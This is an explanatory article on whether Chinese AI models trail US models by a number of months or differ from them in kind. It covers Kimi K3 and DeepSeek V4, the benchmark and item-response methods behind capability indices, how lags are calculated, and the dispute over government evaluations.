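# Do AI models from China and other countries trail US models by months, or differ from them in kind?

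## What would it mean for one country's AI models to follow another's, or to differ from them?

The strongest general-purpose AI models come from a few companies in the United States, and their closest competitors are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI, a research organisation, scores models on a single scale of capability. Every leading model on that scale since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Chinese models may be developing in the same way as American ones but later, so that a Chinese model today resembles an American one from several months earlier. Or they may be developing differently, because their makers have fewer advanced chips, less capital and different laws. In that case the time lag is only one of several differences, and perhaps not the most important.

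Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI launched on July 16, 2026, showed how hard it is to tell whether Chinese models follow US models or differ from them. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed K3 behind only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. K3 beat both in a ranking of models by the web interfaces they write. A week after the launch, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint test of its hacking ability, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In an attack on a simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. By then, commentators already disagreed about how K3 compared with US models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared the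 US lead gone, while *On Kimi K3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, put the model at least four months behind, and probably six.

### Who builds the models, and how

In the US, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude (Opus, Fable and Mythos are all Claude models), and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, compete with them. More companies compete in China. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model upset stock markets around the world. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has roughly 300 employees, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes GLM, and the technology group Alibaba makes Qwen. Tencent, Xiaomi, MiniMax, ByteDance and the consumer-internet company Meituan also have their own models. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 matched OpenAI and Anthropic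 releases from February 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

"The US lead" is therefore an imprecise phrase. That July, Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the US institute Ai2, ranked Moonshot third among the world's developers in his newsletter Interconnects, ahead of SpaceXAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. By his ranking, only two companies held the lead. Such rankings also change quickly. By mid-September, Moonshot's K3 had dropped to ninth on Artificial Analysis's list, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

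All these companies build their models in broadly the same way. A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text and code through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece. In the next stage, post-training, the developer uses worked examples and rewards for successful attempts at tasks to shape the model's skills, its manner and what it refuses to do. A developer can also take a shortcut, called distillation, by training on the outputs of a stronger model.

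Both stages require compute, the calculation that chips perform, and the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Serving a finished model to customers also takes compute, so a company short of chips has to ration them between its researchers and its users. A common way to save compute is a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 "experts", of which 16 are active at a time. thezvi calculates that about 50 billion parameters are in use at once.

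After training a model, a company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models, or publish the weights so that anyone can download, alter and run the model. Most Chinese models are open-weight in this second sense, as Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explains in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

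People argue about the results using benchmarks, which are standard tests. Some are sets of questions with known answers. Others give the model a long task, such as repairing a program. Arena ranks models by having people vote between the outputs of two models. An index combines the scores from many benchmarks into one number. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so some testers use held-out benchmarks, whose questions they keep secret.

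### The argument over Kimi K3

The claim that China had caught up was persuasive largely because K3's strength was unexpected. A week before its launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs had too little compute to truly reach the frontier, and Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the usual estimate of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". Alberto put the gap at zero in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, but conceded in the same essay that Anthropic and OpenAI "remain slightly ahead". Moonshot's own announcement put K3's overall performance below that of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

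Sceptics criticised the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) sorted Moonshot's 35 published results by subject. Twenty-four concerned vision or agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out with tools), few involved serious mathematics, and none concerned hacking, biology or very long documents. Such results can show that K3 is excellent at some things, but not that it has reached parity overall. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor quoted by thezvi, thought K3 was roughly where the existing trend would predict. An early, unofficial score on Epoch AI's scale was consistent with his view, placing K3 on the Chinese trend line. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had moved to OpenAI, judged K3 about equal in coding sessions to the best public models of early 2026. Ball has an obvious interest in the matter, but he also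 said that copying could not explain the model away, which someone simply defending OpenAI would be unlikely to say.

In Interconnects, Lambert took a position between these views. He estimated the gap at three to five months, down from six to nine, and saw K3 as evidence that Chinese companies "can do more than just fast following", meaning more than quickly reproducing what US companies have shown to work.

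The disagreement is partly about what "caught up" means. Axios argued that K3 did not have to be the best model to upset the market, since a customer may well prefer a near-frontier model that costs 40% less and runs on the customer's own machines. China had caught up by that customer's standard, but not by that of an official worried about cyberattacks. People also disagreed about which US models to count. Anthropic let only a limited group of organisations use Mythos, its most capable model, so Mythos hardly appeared in public rankings, but thezvi still compared K3 with it and judged that K3 fell short.

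On overall capability, the sceptics had the better case. The claim of parity relied heavily on a few rankings from launch week, when a new model looks its best, and the government test showed a wide gap on a long, difficult task. But the sceptics were arguing for a short gap, measured in months, and nobody in the dispute denied that K3 was closer to the leaders than most people had predicted.

The question also figured in the US debate over AI regulation. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called the release of Kimi K3 "concerning", and Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how he used the fear of losing the AI race to argue for a hands-off policy in the US.

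### A lag and a difference in kind

The lag view can be written as a simple relation. Let US(t) be the capability of the best US model at date t, and China(t) that of the best Chinese one. Then

China(t) = US(t − L)

In words, Chinese capability today equals US capability L months ago.

With a single number for each model, this relation shows very little. As long as the US curve keeps rising and the Chinese curve stays below it, some value of L will satisfy the equation on any date, whatever the models are like. A decathlete may match a rival's total from three years earlier even if one earned it by throwing and the other by running. The lag view becomes a real claim about the world only when it adds that L stays fairly steady over time and is about the same in coding, mathematics, hacking and everything else. If both are true, a Chinese model resembles an older US model in its mix of abilities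 as well as its overall score.

The divergence view concerns the differences that remain between models of equal capability. If a Chinese and a US model have the same overall score but differ in their strengths, design, openness or conduct, a time lag can't explain the difference, whatever their release dates. Comparing K3 with Fable 5 therefore confuses being behind with being different. A fairer comparison is with a US model from some months earlier, which by the early Epoch AI score meant something between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Models from companies in the same country, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, also differ, so a national difference has to be larger or more consistent than those differences.

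The two views lead to different expectations on four points.

| | Lag view | Divergence view |
|---|---|---|
| Size and steadiness of the gap | L changes slowly and is similar across subjects | L varies by subject, and Chinese models may lead in some |
| Pattern of strengths | Scores resemble those of an older US model with the same total | Scores have peaks and troughs that the matching US model lacks |
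| Origin of design ideas | Main ideas appear in US models first, and Chinese companies adopt them later | Chinese companies originate designs that suit their own constraints |
| Behaviour | Manner, refusals and political answers resemble those of older US models | Differences in conduct persist at equal capability |

If Chinese models strictly lagged US ones, none would ever rank first in anything, because each would perform like an older US model, which could not beat the current ones. K3's first place for web interfaces contradicts this. But one win among dozens of tests is weak evidence, since a company can train a model to do well on a popular ranking.

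A steady gap, on the other hand, doesn't show that the follower could take the lead. Interconnects points out that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method, because the leader has already found out what works. A follower could therefore stay close with far less money and still have no obvious way to pass the leader. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, raised the same doubt in a January 2026 interview quoted in Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*. He said Chinese models were perhaps "a matter of months" behind and asked whether their makers could produce something new beyond the frontier.

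According to TechCentral.ie (2026), Hassabis's evidence was the lack of a Chinese breakthrough comparable to the transformer, the Google design that underlies today's language models. That is a very high bar, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not invent the transformer either. Ideas are also hard to assign to a country. Lambert traces one of K3's main design changes to a family of methods that academic researchers did much to develop, and finds related designs in Alibaba's Qwen and in US models from Nvidia and Ai2.

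Behaviour can also be hard to classify as a lag or a difference in kind. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to break into systems. This could reflect a different attitude to risk in China, or a lag in safety practice of the kind a small company makes up later.

### Who holds which view

The lag view tends to come from people who measure models or compete with them. Besides Epoch AI and Hassabis, they include the US government's testing centre, which put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In February, before K3, Lambert (2026) described a gap of about six months that was "holding steady" in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. thezvi thinks China is following deliberately because its leaders know they are short of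 compute, so they let US companies find the way and concentrate on efficiency and wide use. None of these people claims that Chinese and US models are alike in every respect.

The view that countries' AI efforts are diverging is most common among people who study policy and industry. Brookings argues that China is "running several different AI races", aimed more at efficient models and wide adoption than at human-level intelligence. It contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that four US companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. *Two Loops* (2026), by the US congressional commission USCC, finds "divergent national strategies". aiproem's *China and the US are Running a Different AI Race* attributes Chinese openness to scarce chips, capital and distribution, and calls it corporate pragmatism. Alberto argues that Moonshot's K3 is good because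 the company's constraints forced its engineers to find savings that richer companies could ignore.

Most of these claims are about countries and companies, and don't by themselves establish whether the models differ. A government can care mainly about factories and adoption while its best labs build much the same thing as OpenAI. Lambert, who has visited the Chinese labs, believes this is roughly the case. He writes in Interconnects that most of them want to build the best intelligence possible, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and that they first published their weights for practical reasons, to win users, attention and feedback.

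Several writers hold both views, which are compatible. Chan says that Chinese models generally lag, offering about 90% of the capability of a US model, and also that they compete on openness and price. A commentary in Caixin Global (2025) describes Chinese companies as quickly replicating US breakthroughs while each country follows its own path. A model can be six months behind in mathematics and coding and still differ from every US model of similar capability in who may download it, or in how it answers questions about Chinese politics. A company decides after training whether to publish a model's weights, and post-training strongly influences the model's political answers, so neither depends on having the most compute.

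How long such differences would last depends on their cause. USCC leaves open whether China's approach reflects a real preference or an adaptation to necessity. Differences caused by a chip shortage could fade if China got more chips, but those that come from law or conviction would probably persist even if Chinese models caught up with US ones.

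## How is a lag in months calculated?

To calculate a lag in months, testers put many test scores on a common scale, then find when the leading country's models passed the follower's current level. Both steps involve choices that can change the result by several months.

### Why a gap in per cent is not a gap in time

In the spring of 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same benchmarks. Both models scored 96% on problems from a mathematics competition, which were too easy to separate them. GPT-5.5 led by 79% to 46% on abstract puzzles and by 71% to 32% on hacking challenges. The gap between the two models therefore ranged from 0 to 39 percentage points, depending on the test.

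Progress over time looks just as uneven. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, nearly fourteen months before OpenAI released GPT-5. In results that Epoch AI collected, Claude scored 7% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier and GPT-5 scored 91%, a gap of 84 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, they scored 1% and 27%, a gap of 26 points. Nobody can convert a gap in scores into months without knowing how hard the test is.

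### Item response theory

Examiners had this problem long before AI researchers did, because they had to compare students who sat different papers. Their solution, item response theory, gives every student an ability and every question a difficulty, both on one scale. CAISI treats models as the students and uses the simplest version of the theory:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. One extra unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%.

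A computer program estimates every model's ability (θ) and every task's difficulty (δ) together by finding the values that best fit the observed successes and failures. A task that only strong models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high θ. This works as long as enough models attempt the same tasks. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

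The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, the task's difficulty, δ, cancels out, and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The stronger model's odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task.

CAISI stretches the scale so that it resembles chess ratings, with every 200 points tripling the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3^2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 has roughly 12.5 times the odds of solving a given task. (In their later report on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI equate 400 points with a tenfold increase. "Triple" is therefore slightly rounded, and the exact figure is nearer 14.)

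Twelve and a half times the odds can look like a huge gap or like almost nothing:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's expected chance | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 48 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 99% | 99.9% | about 1 |

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index adds

Epoch AI's single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses the same theory with less detailed data. CAISI knows which tasks each model solved, while Epoch often has only a total score for each benchmark. A total score doesn't show how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, but if they range from trivial to nearly impossible, the score climbs slowly as ability increases.

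Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, therefore give each benchmark a slope, α, as well as a difficulty:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

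The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model doesn't have to be tested on all of them, because models tested on several of them link the rest together. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index was launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time.

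The fit does not use release dates, so the steady rise in the best models' scores over time is a finding rather than something built into the method. Converting scores into months relies on that rise.

The index also excludes rankings by users' votes, because Epoch needs scores between 0 and 1. Kimi K3's first place for web interfaces therefore does not count towards its ECI. More fundamentally, the formula assumes that one number can capture a model's capability. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case", but they kept the assumption because it is simple and the resulting rankings looked sensible.

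### From points to months

A lag in months can be measured in two ways. A backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. A forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. Most published figures are backward-looking because they can be calculated from past results, while a forward-looking lag has to be forecast.

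Even the backward-looking lag takes some judgement, because scores jump with new releases and a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier US leader's score exactly. scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. Counting from the release of the nearest US leader above the Chinese model makes the lag too short, because the Chinese model has not quite reached that level. Counting from the nearest US leader below makes it too long. The third way is to draw a trend line through each country's successive best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines.

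scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which launched on July 16, 2026. That put it just below GPT-5.4 Pro and just above GPT-5.3 Codex, both from OpenAI.

| Method | What K3 is compared with | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest leader above | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 5, 2026) | 4.4 months |
| Nearest leader below | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 5, 2026) | 5.3 months |
| Trend lines | All frontier models of each country | 6.1 months |

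scaling01 prefers trend lines because they depend less on the timing of any single release and show whether the gap is widening. Their weakness is that they smooth over sudden change. If K3 was a real break with the Chinese trend, the line would hide part of it.

The range from 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the four weeks between two OpenAI releases. The uncertainty in K3's own score is much larger, too large to justify giving the lag to one decimal place. By September, Epoch AI put K3 at 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. The central score still fell between the same two OpenAI models, so the lag calculated from them did not change. But a score at the bottom of the interval would match US models from November and December 2025, for a lag of seven to eight months, while a score at the top would reduce the lag to about three to four months.

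The choice of scale matters at least as much. When scaling01 applied the same methods to the Artificial Analysis index, K3's lag fell to between 1.2 and 1.6 months by neighbours and 2.9 months by trend lines. Agentic work and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths, make up 58% of that index's weight.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Epoch AI's figure of seven months for Chinese models is a daily average since 2023. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and counted the time since the leading US model was last no better, treating scores within one point as equal. This lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. A launch-day figure, like those for K3, measures the lag at a low point, while a daily average includes the time between releases. K3's five-month lag is therefore weaker evidence of catching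 up than it seems next to the seven-month average.

### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

The quickest way to convert a gap in points into months is to divide it by the rate at which the top score rises. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a gap of 8 points is 8/14 of a year, or about seven months.

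Yet in May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones and reported an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of only four months. (This is close to comparing China with the US, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed.) Epoch noted that 8 points was also about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart.

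Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch repeatedly draws a random sample of the benchmark results and recalculates every model's score. If the open model scores higher than an older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up, even if it is probably worse. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

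For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in Epoch's data at the end of May, scored 151.6, almost 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. The first leader with a higher central score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on November 18, 2025. Counting from that date gives a lag of a little over six months. But Gemini 3 Pro was only about 2 points ahead of K2.6, and the next leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, was less than 3 points ahead. If K2.6 beat both in one recalculation out of twenty, it would count as level with them, and the lag would be counted from February 5, when the next leaders appeared. The same scores would then give a lag of under four months.

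The remaining one-month difference, between six and seven months, probably comes from the jumps between releases. Epoch counts the lag from when a better leader appears, which amounts to using the nearest leader above, the method that gives the shorter lag, whereas dividing the gap by 14 points a year assumes smooth progress.

The four-month figure is a narrower measure, roughly how long US companies have been clearly ahead of the best open model. Six or seven months is a better estimate of the backward-looking lag, because the 5% rule always counts uncertainty in the follower's favor. The less certain a model's score is, the more easily it counts as having caught up, so noisier data tend to produce a shorter lag.

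Dividing by the leader's speed also has a drawback, because that speed changes. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only about 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag was a gap of about 3.5 points, compared with about 8 now. The lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in capability grows. thezvi made this point about K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

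A forward-looking lag depends on the follower's speed instead. If both countries progress at the same steady rate, the two lags are equal, but if the follower is slower, the forward-looking lag is longer. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and found that it would reach 161, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in March 2027. scaling01 counts the forward-looking lag from the announcement of Mythos, which makes it eleven months. Counted from K3's launch, the wait would be less than eight months.

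## How far behind are Chinese models on current tests?

In 2026, most tests put the best Chinese models between three and eight months behind the best US ones. Part of that range reflects progress during the year, but much of it comes from the choice of tests.

Epoch AI and CAISI are the best-known sources of such figures, and others joined them in the second half of the year. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight and closed models only on hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, though it doesn't state a lag in months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long open-weight models took to match particular closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind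 Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent count, made on December 3. It finds when a closed model first reached each leading open model's score.

| Date | Source | Models behind the frontier | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese model on each day since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five subjects, two of them held out | About 8 months |
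| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight model on each day since January | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks in four subjects, one of them held out | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Preliminary score on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
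| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | Four benchmarks of agentic work | 4.8 and 6 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries covers the longest period. A Chinese model first scored higher than GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. That put the gap at about eight months, the same as CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring.

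Several later results suggest that the gap then narrowed. Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking. Its newer range is 4 to 7 months, though this fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. In the simulated attack on a corporate network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. CAISI's estimate of the lag also fell, from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, which came out less than two months later.

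But CAISI changed its tests between May and July. The May evaluation included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro did badly. The July results leave those puzzles out and add a second hacking test. On the seven non-hacking tests that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 was at most about two percentage points ahead of V4 Pro, and on one of CAISI's own programming tests it was two points behind. Some of the two-month improvement may therefore come from the new mix of tests.

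Results from Cloutier and colleagues suggest that open-weight models are catching up faster. On their tests, these models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the current, agentic period. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each generation, but that depends on choosing Opus 4.5 as the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it.

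Even for a single pair of models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, the estimated lag depends on how it is scored. Raschka puts it at only 130 days, counting from the release of o1-preview to the release of R1 in January 2025. Cloutier and colleagues found that DeepSeek did not catch up with o1-preview until it updated R1 four months later.

Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro needs similar care. By the same count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, but on Epoch's scale it was about five months behind. If the two scales still differ by that much, K3.1 Pro would be four or five months behind on Epoch's. This conversion relies on only one model, but it suggests that the drop from seven months to three is partly due to the change of scale. No later all-round estimate from CAISI is available to check this. Its July report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 covers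 only hacking, and the two institutes placed K3 on their trend chart using a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

### Gaps in per cent

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put it at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a figure of about 3% by October. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best US model only 2.7% ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed".

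In the spring of 2026, the US lead was either under 3% or around 10%, depending on the source. These percentages are hard to compare with each other or with months, because they also depend on where each scale starts and how quickly scores rise on it. At the end of May, Kimi K2.6 was 5% below the best US model on Epoch's index and about six months behind. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8% below the best US model on the index that Raschka used, but only three months behind.

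China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Zhang believes that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. The estimate of two to three months is close to Raschka's, but two to three years is hard to reconcile with Epoch's data, in which the gap has not exceeded 14 months since 2023.

### Public and held-out tests

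Chinese models tend to look better on public tests. In the spring of 2026, researchers compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight held out. For each benchmark they set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each.

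Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the held-out tests. The results barely changed when the researchers counted only Chinese open-weight models.

Tuning for public tests could explain the difference. The questions and answers may end up in the training data, because they are on the internet and are difficult to filter out. Developers can also build and train on practice tasks that closely resemble the test, which Cloutier and colleagues describe as easy to do. They write that Kimi K3 may have scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of benchmarks, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work at SemiAnalysis, partly because Anthropic has better software around the model.

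US companies can also tune their models for public tests, so tuning explains the pattern only if Chinese companies do it more. Epoch AI considers that plausible and warns that its own estimate of the gap may therefore be too small. One reasonable motive is that a smaller company depends more on benchmark scores to find faults and attract attention, while a company with millions of paying customers learns from them what its model does badly. But the claim that Chinese companies tune more is inferred from the scores, and nobody has shown it directly.

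Flaws in the testing may also help explain the held-out results. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of sending the questions to the developer. If the host sets up a model incorrectly, the model can perform worse than it should, and the error can be hard to notice. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

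The biggest complication is that held-out tests often cover different skills from public ones. Abstract puzzles and research-level mathematics are mostly held out, while school mathematics and science questions are mostly public. In late 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only on benchmarks with published names and histories. The model scored 93% on a mathematics competition, slightly better than GPT-5, but only 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges on which GPT-5 scored 74%. Because Cybench is public, the gap can't be due to held-out questions.

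Nor do Chinese models always do badly on held-out tests. Kimi K3 came second on a private test of long office tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, which are also held out, it scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%, as The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported. (OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, but that would not help Anthropic.)

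Held-out tests are still the better guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. The difference of about four months between the two kinds of test probably overstates the effect of tuning, because it also includes the difference in skills.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4

A developer and an outside tester can reach very different estimates of how far a model trails. DeepSeek's published results put its V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI, an outside tester, placed it level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

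CAISI's own scores contain both answers. Its nine benchmarks included six public tests of science, mathematics and bug-fixing. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of them and was at most five percentage points behind on the other two. The remaining three tests were much worse for it:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (held out) | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, rewriting a program in another language (held out) | 60% | 44% |
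| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 46% | 32% |

CAISI weights its five subjects equally, so these three tests made up about half of the total weight, although they were only a third of the tests. The puzzles were V4 Pro's only test in one subject, the hacking challenges were its only test in another, and PortBench counted for half the score in a third subject. If every benchmark had counted equally, V4 Pro would probably have come out closer to the frontier. But three of the six tests on which it did well were school mathematics competitions, with every score at 90% or above, and it would be hard to justify giving each of those as much weight as all of hacking.

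One objection to CAISI is that it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also administers the limits on chip sales to China, and a wide gap would make those limits look effective. Outsiders can't check PortBench, because CAISI keeps the tasks secret and, as of May, had not published a detailed description of the test. V4 Pro's hacking score was partly an estimate based on a subset of the challenges.

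CAISI replies that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. This rules out dropping tests because V4 Pro did well on them. But the set could still have favored US models from the start, and CAISI had some idea of the weaknesses of earlier DeepSeek and Moonshot models because it had tested them. The same complaint applies more strongly to DeepSeek's choice of tests, since a developer decides which scores to publish after seeing them.

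How a test is run can affect scores as much as its questions do. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public bug-fixing test, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, software and the amount of text a model may produce. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it used a short prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to format its answer. Without that prompt, the model's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower, which is more than the gap between most leading models on those tests.

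To show that V4 Pro was running properly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics competition. These checks are useful but cover only questions and answers. In PortBench and the hacking challenges, a model works through many steps with tools, using a general-purpose agent program that CAISI supplies. A model that does well on the question-and-answer tests could still be poorly suited to that program.

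One setting clearly favours the US side. For the July capability tests, CAISI used versions of the US models with their outer safeguards switched off so that they would not refuse hacking tasks, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. This is the right choice for measuring what US companies have achieved, though a customer comparing products would see a smaller gap in hacking.

Similar results from other testers are the best support for CAISI's figures. Epoch AI placed Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, less than two points above GPT-5, which CAISI considered V4 Pro's equal. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 overall with GPT-5.2, and Cloutier and colleagues, using entirely different tests, found that GLM-5.2 had just passed GPT-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI both likened GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, but they work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

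CAISI's reports also include results that favor Chinese models, which suggests that CAISI was not simply trying to belittle them. For example, V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. An estimated lag of eight months may be somewhat too long for V4 Pro, given the weighting and the settings, but DeepSeek's estimate of two months is much less credible. A lag of six to eight months best fits the evidence from that spring.

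### Open against closed, and China against the US

Many of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. For the past two years, that has been nearly the same as comparing China with the US.

The two comparisons differ more in earlier years. Until the middle of 2024, Meta's Llama models were among the strongest open-weight models. Raschka found Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind the closed frontier when Meta released it, at a time when Chinese models were much further back. This helps explain why Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for open-weight models between January 2023 and October 2025, but seven months for Chinese models over nearly the same period. (The different rules for deciding when a model has caught up also contribute.)

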